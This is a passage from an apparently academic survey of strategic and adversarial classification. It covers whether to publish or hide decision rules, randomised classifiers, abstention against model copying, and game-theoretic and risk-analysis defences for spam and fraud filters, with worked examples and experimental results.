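Some of these applicants learned only from friends and friends of friends on the site's social network. One already qualified but saw mostly denials around her, so she changed her features, which lost her the loan. Another could have reached the threshold but didn't try because it seemed too far away. Aiming slightly above the estimated threshold helps, but closing the gap took about 1,000 examples per applicant and a safety margin worth 10% of the most they would spend.

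In this model, secrecy changes outcomes only for people who would pass the rule if it were published but fail it when it is hidden. The price of opacity is the share of deserving people whom secrecy excludes minus the share of undeserving people it excludes. The published rule already misclassified those undeserving people, so if it is wrong about 5% of people and hiding it changes the outcome for more than 10%, the price is positive. The price can also be negative, and Ghalme and colleagues constructed a population in which it stayed negative even as people's estimates of the rule improved.

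The comparison is somewhat unfair to secrecy, because the bank hides a rule it designed for applicants who know it. If applicants could learn nothing about the rule and so did not change their scores, a hidden threshold of 0 would make no errors either. The errors occur because applicants know the rule imperfectly and the bank cannot predict how they will respond. Ghalme and colleagues prove that a bank able to predict the responses could learn a good hidden rule, but they consider this less realistic.

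For spam, the same reasoning favours secrecy. If only malicious senders respond to the filter, secrecy excludes only malicious senders, so the price of opacity for any fixed filter is zero or negative. A legitimate sender who rewrites a blocked newsletter is in the same position as the loan applicants, but the 2004 model has no such senders. In that model, the weak premise of the argument is that secrecy keeps the attacker from learning about the filter.

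### Publishing part of a rule

A decision-maker can also reveal some information and withhold the rest. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues consider people who assign probabilities to the possible rules. The decision-maker names a set of rules that must include the true one, and people then update their probabilities.

In one of their examples, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and people with at least 1.9 are qualified. Acceptance is worth just enough to justify raising a score by one point, so nobody raises theirs by more. The best threshold to publish is 2, the highest possible score. Everyone above 1 then reaches it, including the unqualified 45% of applicants between 1 and 1.9, so accuracy is only 55%.

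Suppose instead that people know only that the threshold is either 1.8 or 2, and think 1.8 is 90% likely. Going from 1.8 to 2 costs 0.2 but raises the chance of acceptance by only 0.1, so unqualified applicants move no further than 1.8, or stay where they are, and fail. Qualified applicants need at most another 0.1 to be certain of passing, so they go to 2, and every decision is now correct.

This works only while people are mistaken about the threshold the decision-maker uses. Applicants who had failed with a score of 1.8 could correct that belief by comparing results. The example also depends on a maximum score of 2. If higher scores were possible, a published threshold of 2.9 would separate the two groups just as well, though qualified people would have to do more to pass.

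Cohen and colleagues also prove more generally that, for a single score and a threshold at least as strict as the true cutoff, full publication minimises the share of qualified people who are rejected. They show that under the same conditions, releasing nothing accepts no more unqualified people than full publication does. When everyone responds to the rule, secrecy can therefore reduce wrongful acceptances but increase wrongful rejections. An email provider whose legitimate senders do not respond to the rule can use secrecy to let through less spam without rejecting more legitimate email.

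Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, study people who assign no probabilities to the possible rules and act only if success is guaranteed. In their example, a firm announces that its interview will test either problem-solving or algorithms, but not which. Applicants have to prepare for both, which favours those who are already good at both. The best amount of ambiguity generally lies between full publication and full secrecy. Ambiguity can make decisions more accurate than they would be if nobody responded to the rule. These results do not carry over easily to spam, because a spammer can profit from a disguise that works against only some of the possible filters.

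### Secrecy while the rule is changing

Hiding a rule can also slow down a decision-maker's learning. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025), Shao, Xie and Yang consider a decision-maker who judges applicants one at a time and can change the rule along the way. Applicants cannot see the current rule but know all the previous ones, much as students know past admission cutoffs. They respond to a weighted average of the previous rules, where the weight is multiplied by γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each step back in time.

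The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many rounds people remember. This is 10 rounds for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

To see how memory increases the number of mistakes, suppose there are many types of applicant, and each applicant can alter their features in one of two ways, A or B. The correct rule accepts B for one type and A for every other type, but the decision-maker does not know which type is the exception. They start by accepting A for everyone and learn which type is the exception from their first mistake. If they publish the corrected rule, they make no more mistakes.

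If the decision-maker hides the new rule, qualified applicants of that type keep choosing A, and the decision-maker keeps rejecting them. After n rounds of the new rule, the old rules still have a share γⁿ of the weight in people's estimates. Applicants switch to B only when this share falls below one half. That takes 7 rounds for γ = 0.9 and 69 for γ = 0.99, and the decision-maker may wrongly reject a qualified applicant in each round.

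In general, hiding the rule can raise the bound on the number of mistakes by a factor of up to about k/(1 − γ), ignoring logarithmic terms. Here k is the largest number of different starting points from which people can end up with the same features. This number matters because people who misjudge a hidden rule may change their features even when no change would succeed, and the decision-maker then cannot tell where they started. Shao and colleagues prove that the factors k and 1/(1 − γ) are each unavoidable in some cases, but not that both always apply together.

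These worst-case bounds apply to a decision-maker who does not randomise, and they assume that at least one available rule would make no mistakes if everyone knew that rule. A cautious method can also keep the number of mistakes proportional to the number of candidate rules, however long people's memories are.

The result concerns people gaming a rule, and the example depends on qualified applicants acting on outdated information. A spammer with outdated information sends messages that the new filter is more likely to catch, so the same delay can help the defender in spam filtering.

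### Choosing a classifier at random

Choosing a classifier at random for each decision prevents people from knowing which one will be used next, however much they observe. Geary and Gouk study a decision-maker who publishes a set of classifiers with their probabilities and draws one at random for each decision. The best mixture is at least as good as the best single classifier, because always using the same classifier is itself a possible mixture.

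A mixture of classifiers can do better than a single one by making gaming less attractive. Suppose acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection to an unqualified applicant, who can satisfy either of two classifiers with effort equivalent to 1.5, or both with effort equivalent to 3. If the decision-maker used only one classifier, the applicant would game it. Against an even mixture, satisfying one classifier brings an expected gain of 1 and satisfying both brings 2, so neither is worth the effort. In a simulated population where mixing worked mainly by discouraging gaming, it cut the error rate from 43% to 34%. On three real datasets, mixtures of two decision trees beat the best single tree when gaming was neither very easy nor very hard.

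Braverman and Garg (2020) had already found that randomisation has an advantage when people have a single feature, in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*. For simple cost functions, nobody has a reason to alter their features under the most efficient random rule.

These results apply to people who get only one decision. A spammer, however, can send many copies of a message, as with the noisy filter described earlier. A disguise that beats one of two equally likely classifiers will get at least half of those copies delivered on average.

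Vorobeychik and Li analyse malicious attackers who first copy the defender's classifiers. The defender has two classifiers with error rates ε₁ and ε₂, where ε₁ is at least as high as ε₂, and they disagree on a share Δ of ordinary items. The defender uses the less accurate one with probability p. An attacker with unlimited observations copies whichever classifier the defender uses more often, so the copy is wrong with probability Δ × min(p, 1 − p). If the defender gives a weight of β to the attacker's error and 1 − β to their own, they maximise

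β × Δ × min(p, 1 − p) − (1 − β) × [p × ε₁ + (1 − p) × ε₂].

As p rises from 0 to ½, the defender's payoff changes at a constant rate of βΔ − (1 − β)(ε₁ − ε₂). If the rate is positive, the best choice is p = ½, and if negative, p = 0. Going above ½ makes the copy more accurate without reducing the defender's own errors. With error rates of 4% and 2% and disagreement on 5% of items, the defender should use each classifier half the time if β is above about 0.29 and otherwise always use the better one.

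The best policy also depends on the kind of attack. In a targeted attack, the attacker creates an item that gets past one chosen classifier. The attack always succeeds if the defender uses that classifier, and succeeds with probability 1 − Δ if the defender uses the other. Targeting the less accurate classifier succeeds with probability 1 − Δ + pΔ, and targeting the more accurate one with probability 1 − pΔ. The attacker targets whichever gives the higher probability, so the defender does best at p = ½, regardless of the error rates.

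Even then, the attack succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2, which is 97.5% in the example above. Two accurate classifiers can disagree on only a few items, so randomising between them offers little protection. This calculation also assumes that the classifiers disagree as often on the attacker's items as on ordinary ones.

An indiscriminate attack affects a broad range of items instead of one chosen item. In the simplest version, it causes errors on a fixed share of items whichever classifier the defender uses, and the defender's ordinary error rate applies to the rest. The defender should then usually use the more accurate classifier every time. Randomising can still help if it leads the attacker to target a classifier that is much harder to attack. Vorobeychik and Li consider spam closer to an indiscriminate attack, and spear phishing, which is aimed at particular people, closer to a targeted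 one.

They derive the choice between even randomisation and none from a model with exactly two classifiers, unlimited observations and an attacker who targets one of the classifiers. If the attacker can find an item that both classifiers get wrong, randomising does not help. In their experiments on Enron emails, the two classifiers used different halves of the features, and the advantage of switching between them shrank as the defender trained on more data, because the classifiers became more alike.

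### Declining to answer

A defender can also withhold some answers, for example by sending transactions to manual review. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) examines how this affects malicious attackers. Suppose a fraud filter accepts transactions with a risk score below b and can send 30% of ordinary transactions to review. It can choose them at random or take the ones closest to b.

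If the attacker knows b and wants a transaction accepted just below it, reviewing the transactions closest to b is the better defence. With random review, the attacker has a 70% chance of success on the first attempt and a 91% chance of at least one success in two attempts.

If the attacker is still trying to find b, reviewing the transactions closest to b reveals that it is nearby, while random reviews reveal nothing about it. Copying a model by querying it already happens on a large scale. Gaikwad cites a February 2026 report in which Anthropic said three competitors had used some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct about 16 million exchanges with its AI model Claude and copy its capabilities.

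Gaikwad compares how many queries an attacker needs to build a copy that disagrees with the classifier on at most a share ε of ordinary items. The number depends on d, the VC dimension of the family of classifiers, which is the largest number of items that the family can label in every possible combination. For linear classifiers, d is the number of features plus one. Leaving out smaller logarithmic factors, the number of queries grows as follows:

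- **Abstaining at random:** Θ(d/ε), in the worst case over distributions of items.
- **Abstaining near the boundary:** Θ(d log(1/ε)).

The symbol Θ means that the number grows in proportion to the expression in brackets. With d = 10 and ε = 1%, d/ε is 1,000, while d log₂(1/ε) is about 66.

The difference is less general than these rates suggest. The two rates are the same up to constants for linear classifiers on well-behaved data, such as normally distributed features. Also, the attacker can choose each query freely in the proof of the faster rate, but is limited to queries that follow the distribution of ordinary items in the proof of the slower one.

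An attacker who can submit any input finds the boundary by bisection, using only "accept" and "reject" answers. Random abstention may add little protection against this attacker, who could repeat any query that went to review and then continue the search.

The faster rate also requires the review zone to be no wider than roughly the precision the attacker wants. A wider zone makes the boundary harder to locate, although an attacker may still be able to find the zone's edge. But a wider zone also sends more legitimate transactions to review, and an attacker willing to make a larger change can aim beyond it.

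Gaikwad tested copying on seven tasks, using a linear classifier for each. One attacker received only labels for randomly chosen queries, while another also received a counterfactual (the nearest point with the other label) for each query. The table shows how many times more queries the label-only attacker needed to reduce disagreement to 2%.

| Task | Features | Times more queries with labels only |
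|---|---|---|
| Predicting income | 68 | More than 25 |
| Recognising questions that ask for a number | 384 | 40 |
| Classifying sentiment | 384 | 200 |
| Detecting toxic comments | 384 | 200 |
| Recognising sports news | 384 | About 5 |
| Telling a handwritten 1 from a 7 | 784 | About 5 |
| Telling T-shirts from pullovers | 784 | About 10 |

These tests confirm that information about the boundary speeds up copying, but they did not use abstention, so they do not measure how much abstention near the boundary reveals. A counterfactual reveals much more than a review does, because a single counterfactual can be enough to copy a linear model, as Otto and colleagues proved.

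The label-only attacker was also weak. On the income task, choosing queries more cleverly cut its disagreement after 1,000 queries from 2.4% to 0.6%. The attacker with counterfactuals reached 0.1%.

Gaikwad tested abstention on two of the tasks, against attackers who knew the boundary and had up to 50 queries. The attackers succeeded in every trial when the filter never abstained or abstained at random on 30% of queries, and in none when it abstained near the boundary. However, the zone around the boundary covered about 90% of the available test items, three times the share withheld at random. A fraud team that reviewed nine out of ten transactions would stop most attacks with little need for a classifier.

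## Defending without knowing the attacker's aims

A defender cannot query an attacker the way an attacker can query a classifier to learn about it. A bank that blocks a fraudulent payment does not find out how much the thief hoped to gain, what the attempt cost, or which other payments the thief considered. The 2004 defence needs all of this information to predict the attack.

A defender who doesn't know the attacker's aims has three main options. The first is to list the possible types of attacker, give each a probability and solve the resulting game. The second is to treat the attack as a random event and estimate its probability by simulating many attackers with different aims. The third is to settle on one aim and assume that, whenever several attacks serve it equally well, the attacker picks the most harmful one.

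### A game with several types of attacker

*Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) models the problem as a Bayesian game, in which a player assigns probabilities to the other player's possible types. Here, the types are the different attackers who might be behind a malicious item. A later section covers how several attackers affect one another.

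In this game, an item is malicious with probability p_a, and a malicious item comes from an attacker of type i with probability pᵢ. An attacker of type i chooses an item v, gains gainᵢ(v) if it passes and loses lossᵢ(v) if the defender catches it. The attacker's gains are the defender's losses, and vice versa. Benign items follow a fixed distribution P₀(v), and the defender loses C(v) for each false positive. Both players know all these numbers, but only the attacker knows the attacker's type. The attacker can send any item, though a less persuasive message has a lower gain, whereas the spammer in the 2004 model had to disguise an original message.

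The defender can use any classifier or any random mixture of classifiers. With five yes-or-no features, there are 32 possible items and more than four billion classifiers, so describing a mixture could take billions of probabilities. But an attacker who sends item v cares only about π(v), the probability that the defender marks v as malicious. For example, the defender can set π = ½ for each of two items by choosing with equal probability between marking both and marking neither, or between marking only the first and marking only the second. Everyone's expected payoff is the same either way, so the defender needs only one probability per item, or 32 in all.

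If type i sends v, the expected payoff is

gainᵢ(v) − π(v) × [gainᵢ(v) + lossᵢ(v)].

The defender loses this amount on each attack and also incurs losses from false positives. Attackers cannot influence false positives, so adding the defender's false-positive losses to the attacker's payoff would not change which attack is best, but it would make the game zero-sum. The defender's equilibrium strategy is therefore minimax, with losses averaged over the types of attacker.

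Let Gᵢ be the most that the defender allows type i to gain on average. To enforce this limit, the defender has to catch tempting items often enough, but catching them more often than necessary only adds false positives. The best detection probability is therefore

π(v) = the largest of 0 and, over all types i, [gainᵢ(v) − Gᵢ] / [gainᵢ(v) + lossᵢ(v)].

The defender only has to choose one limit for each type, so as to minimise

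p_a × the sum over i of pᵢ × Gᵢ + (1 − p_a) × the sum over v of C(v) × P₀(v) × π(v).

The defender can carry out this strategy using only threshold classifiers. For each item v, the defender draws a number t uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and marks v as malicious if π(v) ≥ t. An item with π(v) = 0.6 has a 60% chance of being marked as malicious.

### A bank with two types of fraudster

Suppose 10 of every 100 payments a bank handles are fraudulent, 70 are small and legitimate, and 20 are large and legitimate. Blocking a legitimate payment costs the bank 2. There are two types of fraudster, and neither loses anything if caught. A specialist gains 10 from a large payment and 4 from a small one, while an all-rounder gains 8 and 6.

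The bank should never block small payments. Blocking all of them would cost 140 in false positives, while the fraud would cost at most 60 even if every fraudster made small payments. The bank therefore only has to decide what share of large payments to block.

| Large payments blocked | Specialist's best average gain | All-rounder's best average gain | Bank's loss if half the fraudsters are specialists | Bank's loss if a fifth are specialists |
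|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 8 | 90 | 84 |
| 25% | 7.5 | 6 | 77.5 | 73 |
| 40% | 6 | 6 | 76 | 76 |
| 60% | 4 | 6 | 74 | 80 |
| 100% | 4 | 6 | 90 | 96 |

Once the bank blocks more than 25% of large payments, all-rounders do better with small ones, so further blocking hurts only specialists. Above 60%, specialists switch to small payments too, and the bank gains nothing from blocking more. The bank should therefore block 60% of large payments if specialists make up more than 40% of fraudsters, and 25% if they make up less.

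The formula for π(v) gives the same answer. For large payments, the specialists' limit of 4 requires a detection probability of (10 − 4)/10 = 0.6, and the all-rounders' limit of 6 requires (8 − 6)/8 = 0.25. The bank uses the higher probability, 0.6.

In equilibrium, the fraudsters must also leave the bank with no reason to change its strategy. If half are specialists, they make large payments 80% of the time. Out of 100 payments, four are then large fraudulent ones worth 10 each. Their total of 40 equals the cost of blocking all 20 large legitimate payments, so the bank gains nothing by blocking more or fewer.

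Fraudsters who depart from this equilibrium cannot push the bank's loss above 74. An all-rounder who keeps making large payments gains only 3.2 on average instead of 6, and the bank saves the difference. This is an advantage over the 2004 formula. The guarantee also holds if fraudsters learn that the bank blocks 60% of large payments, as long as they cannot predict which ones.

Fraudsters benefit from belonging to a rare type. When specialists fall from half of all fraudsters to a fifth, each one's average gain rises from 4 to 7.5. Roussillon and Loiseau saw the same effect in a simulated game with 101 possible attacks and two types of attacker, one preferring high-numbered attacks and the other low-numbered ones. When the type that preferred low-numbered attacks made up 5% of attackers, it could use more rewarding attacks than when the two types were equally common.

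### From one known attacker to several types

The Bayesian game extends an earlier model from *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016), which has a single attacker whose aims the defender knows. In that model, the attacker keeps the reward from an attack even if the defender detects it, but then incurs a fixed penalty. This suits malware in an app store, because the malware's owner may profit before the store removes it. Dritsoula and colleagues acknowledge that it does not suit a spam filter, because a blocked message never reaches its reader.

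In equilibrium, the defender ranks items by how much the attacker would gain from them and marks everything above a randomly chosen threshold as malicious. This reduces the number of classifiers to consider from 2 to the power |V| to |V| + 1, where |V| is the number of possible items. With five features, there are 33 classifiers instead of more than four billion. The attacker imitates normal behaviour, but only among the most rewarding items.

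Roussillon and Loiseau let both the attacker's reward and the penalty for detection depend on the item. The defender then can't rank items by reward alone, because an attack with a high reward may also carry a heavy penalty. Their defender ranks items by π(v) instead.

The game is easy to solve because the defender's loss mirrors the attacker's gain and the defender can check any number of items. Without these features, uncertainty about the attacker's type can make a game much harder to solve. *Open problem* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a game in which the defender can protect only a limited number of targets and does not know the attacker's type. Even when every target and type is listed explicitly, it is not known whether an equilibrium can be found in polynomial time.

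A computer can solve the classification game exactly in time polynomial in the number of items, but this is too slow when items have many features, so Roussillon and Loiseau also estimate the limits Gᵢ from a sample of labelled data. They prove that the probability of missing the exact optimum falls exponentially as the sample grows, although the rate may be slow. In random games with four types of attacker and 524,288 possible items, 100 examples gave a nearly optimal defence, but never an exactly optimal one.

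### The credit-card simulation

Roussillon and Loiseau also applied the method to 284,807 payments that European cardholders made in September 2013, of which 0.172% were fraudulent. They used only the amount of each payment, out of 31 recorded features, and replaced the recorded frauds with a simulated attacker. The attacker gained the full amount of a payment if it went through and nothing otherwise. Blocking a legitimate payment cost the bank a fixed share of that payment.

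The bank blocked payments of €700 about 90% of the time when this share was 0.6%, but only about 10% of the time when it was 7.4%. Even a small cost per false positive matters because there are about 580 legitimate payments for every fraudulent one.

With a single attacker type, the formula for the detection probability reduces to 1 − G/amount, or zero for amounts below G, where G is the fraudster's average gain per attempt. G was therefore about €70 in the first case and €630 in the second. Because the bank never blocked payments smaller than G, a fraudster could earn almost that much with certainty by making payments just under it.

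The simulation shows what an optimal defence looks like on real payment amounts, but not how well it would catch real fraudsters. It also has only one type of attacker, so it does not test the model's main purpose of handling uncertainty about the attacker's aims.

### Where the probabilities come from

A bank may not know what share of its fraudsters are specialists. *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution* (2026) notes that these probabilities may come from empirical data. Roussillon and Loiseau's training method does not need them in advance, because the labelled sample reflects how common each type is. They also give a method that learns during use by adjusting the limits after every item. Its total loss exceeds the best fixed strategy's by an amount that grows only with the square root of the number of items classified.

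Both methods still require the defender to know what each type of attacker would gain from each item, and to identify the type responsible after an attack. Investigators might be able to do this in some fraud cases, but a defender can often learn little about a spammer's costs or aims from a blocked message.

If the probabilities remain unknown, the defender can choose a strategy that works reasonably well whatever they are. In the example above, blocking 40% of large payments limits both types of attacker to an average gain of 6. The bank then loses 76 regardless of the share of specialists, only slightly more than the 74 or 73 it would lose if it knew the share and chose the best strategy.

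An attacker type missing from the list is a more serious problem. A fraudster who gained 30 from each successful large payment would still make an average of 18 per attempt if the bank blocked 40% of large payments, and the bank could not have learned this from its calculation.

### Forecasting the attack

Adversarial risk analysis is used to advise only one player, who treats the opponent's action as a random event and maximises expected utility instead of searching for an equilibrium. Naveiro and colleagues, whose reformulation of the 2004 formula appeared in the first section, apply it to classification.

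A classifier that ignores attackers estimates how likely a message is to be spam if its sender originally wrote it as x'. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) explains that an attack-aware classifier instead estimates how likely a message is to be spam if it arrived as x'. The two probabilities differ because a spammer may have written a different message and changed it to x'.

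To derive the decision rule, start with the expected utility of assigning class c to the message:

U_C(c, +) × P(+|x') + U_C(c, −) × P(−|x').

By Bayes' theorem, P(+|x') is proportional to P(+) × P(x'|+), and P(−|x') is proportional to P(−) × P(x'|−). P(x'|−) is the same as in clean training data, and P(x'|+) is the weighted sum over possible originals given in the first section. The best choice is therefore to mark x' as malicious when

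the sum over x of P(attacker turns x into x' | x, +) × P(x|+) > [U_C(−,−) − U_C(+,−)] × P(−) × P(x'|−) / ([U_C(+,+) − U_C(−,+)] × P(+)).

The defender can estimate everything except the attack probabilities from clean data. To estimate those, Naveiro and colleagues simulate the attacker's decision:

1. Draw a random value for each thing the defender does not know about the attacker: the gain from success, the loss from being caught, the cost of changes, the attitude to risk, and the attacker's beliefs about which messages the filter will catch.
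2. Find the attack on x that has the highest expected utility for an attacker with these values.
3. Repeat this K times and count how often the best attack turns x into x'. The share of draws in which it does is the estimated probability.

Suppose a disguise costs 6, and the defender thinks evasion is worth between 4 and 9 to the attacker, with all values equally likely. The attacker uses the disguise only if evasion is worth more than 6, which the defender considers 60% likely. The defender therefore adds 60% of the original's probability to the disguised version's and leaves 40% with the unaltered one.

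This also helps against the lazy spammers described earlier. If a message has a 40% chance of arriving unaltered, the filter catches it when its log-odds exceed the old threshold by more than 0.92.

### The Spambase experiment

Naveiro and colleagues tested the method on Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails, of which 1,813 are spam. They represented each email by 54 yes-or-no features, each recording whether a particular word appeared. They trained naive Bayes on three quarters of the emails and used the rest for testing, repeating this 100 times with different splits. The simulated spammer could add at most one word to a message, and adding one lowered the spammer's payoff by 0.5. Getting the message through raised the payoff by 5, and being caught lowered it by 5.

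The attack-aware classifier was more than 90% accurate on the attacked emails. With equal penalties for both kinds of error and little uncertainty about the attacker's beliefs, its accuracy was 91.9%, compared with 76.1% for plain naive Bayes. It missed 17.7% of spam and marked 1.9% of legitimate mail as spam, while naive Bayes missed 50% of spam and marked about 7% of legitimate mail. (The paper prints a false-positive rate of 0.680 for naive Bayes, but only 0.068 fits the reported accuracy.)

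The aware classifier did better under attack than naive Bayes did without an attack, mainly because it produced fewer false positives, as in the 2004 experiment.

These results come from a favourable test, because the spammer's gains, costs and attitude to risk were set to the averages of the values the defender considered possible. Naveiro and colleagues also ran tests in which the spammer's beliefs about the filter differed from those the defender expected. Accuracy stayed above 89% when the differences followed the type of distribution the defender had assumed, and above 87% when they followed another type.

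They also compared the method with a game-theoretic defence that assumed exact knowledge of the spammer's beliefs. The two performed similarly when the spammer behaved almost as expected, and the aware classifier did better when the spammer's beliefs differed more from that assumption. But allowing for too much uncertainty made the aware classifier less accurate against a predictable spammer.

The tests changed only the spammer's beliefs, however, and left the aims and available attacks as the defender expected. They did not include lazy spammers, against whom the classifier could still do badly. The defender thought a spammer was very unlikely to leave a message unaltered, so unaltered messages had little weight in the sum. If sending a message unaltered is not the best choice in any simulated draw, its estimated probability is zero, as in the 2004 formula.

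Naveiro and colleagues suggest adding one to the count for every possible attack when the number of draws is small, which prevents such zeros. With 1,000 draws and 55 possible attacks, an attack that is never drawn would have a probability of 1/1,055. The filter would again catch unaltered spam, but only messages whose log-odds were at least 7 above the old threshold.

### What the simulation costs

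To classify one message, the defender has to run K simulations for every original it could have come from. If the spammer can add one word out of 54, there are at most 55 possible originals, including the message itself. With K = 1,000, the defender simulates up to 55,000 decisions per message. If the spammer can add two words, there are up to 1,486 possible originals, and with no limit on changes, the count grows exponentially with the number of words.

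Naveiro and colleagues reduce the work by checking only a random sample of the possible originals and stopping early once the message is clearly malicious. When they sampled half of the originals, accuracy on Spambase fell only from 91.9% to 90.5%, and classification was typically twice as fast. When they sampled a tenth, accuracy fell to 84.1%. Spreading the work over 16 processor cores made it almost five times faster.

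They used the half-sized sample to test attacks with up to two added words on three collections of email.

| Collection | Classifier | Accuracy | Legitimate mail marked as spam | Spam missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | Attack-aware | 90.4% | 3.7% | 18.7% |
| Spambase | Naive Bayes | 72.4% | 6.6% | 60.1% |
| Enron-Spam | Attack-aware | 82.4% | 13.2% | 30.5% |
| Enron-Spam | Naive Bayes | 53.4% | 28.3% | 100% |
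| Ling-Spam | Attack-aware | 95.8% | 3.9% | 5.7% |
| Ling-Spam | Naive Bayes | 80.0% | 4.0% | 100% |

The aware classifier performed best on all three, but on Enron-Spam it still blocked more than one in eight legitimate messages, too many for an ordinary inbox.

*Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) proposes a version for larger problems. It simulates attacks during training instead of when each message arrives, so most of the computation is done before the classifier is used. It works with differentiable classifiers, which include most neural networks. The method resembles the retraining methods described earlier, except that the simulated attackers reflect the defender's uncertainty about the real one.

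### Beliefs about beliefs

The attacker's belief about which messages the filter will catch is the hardest thing to simulate. It depends on how the attacker thinks the filter works, including what the attacker thinks the defender expects. To simulate it, the defender would need beliefs about the attacker's beliefs about the defender's beliefs, and so on.

In the earlier bank example, the bank's policy depends on where this reasoning stops. Suppose the bank always makes the best reply to a single forecast, and half the fraudsters are specialists. If the bank expects fraudsters to assume that it blocks nothing, it will forecast large fraudulent payments and block every large payment. Fraudsters who anticipate this will make small payments, and the bank will lose 90. If the bank foresees those small payments, it will block nothing, because blocking small payments is too expensive. Fraudsters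 who anticipate that will make large payments, and the bank will again lose 90. Each further step of reasoning switches the bank between the same two policies, while the equilibrium strategy of blocking 60% of large payments limits the loss to 74.

Naveiro and colleagues recommend stopping when the defender has no more information to add, and using a neutral probability distribution for anything still unknown. In the spam experiment, they stopped after one step. The defender calculated the probability that each altered message was spam, assuming the spammer was certain to make any change that could turn a spam message into it. The simulated spammer's belief was then a random value centred on this probability.

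This stopping point is somewhat arbitrary, but standard game theory's assumption of common knowledge is hard to justify in security. A defender who bases the forecast on many possible beliefs is also less exposed to mistakes than one who relies on a single belief. The tests with mistaken beliefs support this, at least for moderate mistakes. They do not cover an attacker who knows the method and reasons one step further than the defender. Against such an attacker, the equilibrium strategy has the stronger guarantee, provided the defender's list of types is right.

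### Assuming the worst of several equally good attacks

Even a defender who knows the attacker's aim may be unable to predict the attack, because several attacks can serve that aim equally well. Suppose an attacker can choose among three attacks:

| Attack | Attacker's gain | Defender's loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 10 |

An optimistic defender expects attack A. A minimax defender prepares for attack C, although C is not in the attacker's interest. In pessimistic optimisation, which lies between the two, the defender assumes that the attacker will choose one of the attacks that suit it best, A or B, and prepares for B because it does more harm.

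Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024), in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, use this idea to train classifiers. If w stands for the classifier's parameters and θ for the attacker's choice, the defender's problem is:

minimise over w: the largest defender's loss F(w, θ) for any θ in S(w),

where S(w) is the set of choices that are best for the attacker against w.

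An indifferent attacker's choice matters to the defender only when their interests are not exactly opposed. In the bank example, a specialist who is indifferent between large and small payments costs the bank 4 on average either way, because the bank loses what the fraudster gains. A spammer, however, may be indifferent between two disguises even though one does the recipient much more harm.

Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg model, described in the first section, avoids such ties by penalizing the attacker more for larger changes, so that there is only one best attack. Benfield and colleagues drop this assumption. Their attacker controls the settings of a program that generates new messages, rather than editing existing ones. They prove that the attacker can have several best settings, but the tie in their example does not matter to the defender because both settings generate exactly the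 same data. Attacks that do different amounts of harm may also tie, but the proof does not show how common this is.

They tested the method on 68,338 emails from 1993 to 2007 and about 3.2 million Amazon reviews of mobile phones and accessories from 1998 to 2014, some of them fake. For each dataset, they trained classifiers on the earliest 2,000 items and tested them on later years. The simulated attacker increased the number of spam emails or fake reviews in the training data by 5% to 25%.

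On the emails, the new method was generally worse than ordinary logistic regression up to 2001 but better in later years. On the reviews, it did no better than logistic regression in 2004 and 2005 but consistently better afterwards. This pattern makes sense if the simulated attacks resemble what spammers did several years later. Smaller amounts of simulated data, 5% or 7.5%, usually worked best.

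The new method did better than Brückner and Scheffer's model on emails from 2003 onwards and at least as well on reviews from 2007 onwards. However, these results count a year as a success if at least one of the tested amounts of simulated data did well, and a defender could not know in advance which amount that would be. The reviews from 2012 to 2014 were the only data on which every amount beat the older model. The results also depended heavily on the starting values of the optimisation. Because the two models generate attacks differently, the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from assuming the worst among equally good attacks.

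### When caution goes too far

An attacker model with too much freedom can make the defender prepare for attacks that nobody would carry out. Largely the same group of researchers raised this problem a year later in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2025). Their example is a phishing email that claims the recipient's account has been compromised. Rewording it to say that the account is in danger gets it past a simple filter, but replacing the text with random letters works even better by the simulated attacker's measure (0.443 against 0.869, where lower is better). An unrestricted attacker would therefore send gibberish, which could not persuade anyone to click on a link.

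To solve this, they require every altered message to stay similar to the original. They measure similarity by comparing the vectors that a language model produces for the two texts, where a score of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. The reworded email scores 0.992 and the gibberish 0.735, so a minimum of 0.9 allows the first and rules out the second. In their experiments, the restricted model did better on average than the unrestricted one.

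The defender still has to choose the minimum. If it is too high, the classifier will be unprepared for larger changes, and if it is too low, the gibberish returns. Pairs of original and altered messages would help set it, but defenders rarely have them. Benfield and colleagues suggest trying several values and keeping the one that works best.

Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2024), in *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense*, measured how much worse an automated defender does when it overestimates an attacker's knowledge. Their study concerns network defense, not classification. It simulates an attacker spreading ransomware through a network of 50 computers while the defender tries to stop it, for example by making computers harder to break into or restoring them to a clean state. The attacker and defender both learned by trial and error over 3,000 simulated attacks.

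One defender trained against an attacker that could see only the computers it controlled and their neighbours, and a second trained against an attacker that could see everything the defender saw. In 500 test runs per setting, the second defender did worse on average. It spent 41.9% of its actions restoring computers, the option with the largest penalty, compared with 33.4% for the first. Each defender did relatively better against the type of attacker it had trained against.

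Part of this disadvantage may come from the training method rather than from pessimism. The defender facing the all-knowing attacker learned early to limit its losses and stopped exploring strategies that could win, and longer training made its results worse. A defender that had found the true minimax strategy might have done better.

The section on sub-optimal attackers gives more direct evidence that caution can harm a classifier's performance, where the minimax threshold produces extra false positives.

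## Several attackers facing one classifier

In the bank game of the previous section, attackers of different types never affected one another. Spammers who face the same filter often do.

A provider may face one spammer of unknown type, one spammer with several techniques, or several spammers at once. These situations are easy to confuse because they can produce the same mix of messages, but they call for different defences once the provider or the spammers adapt.

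### When several attackers amount to one

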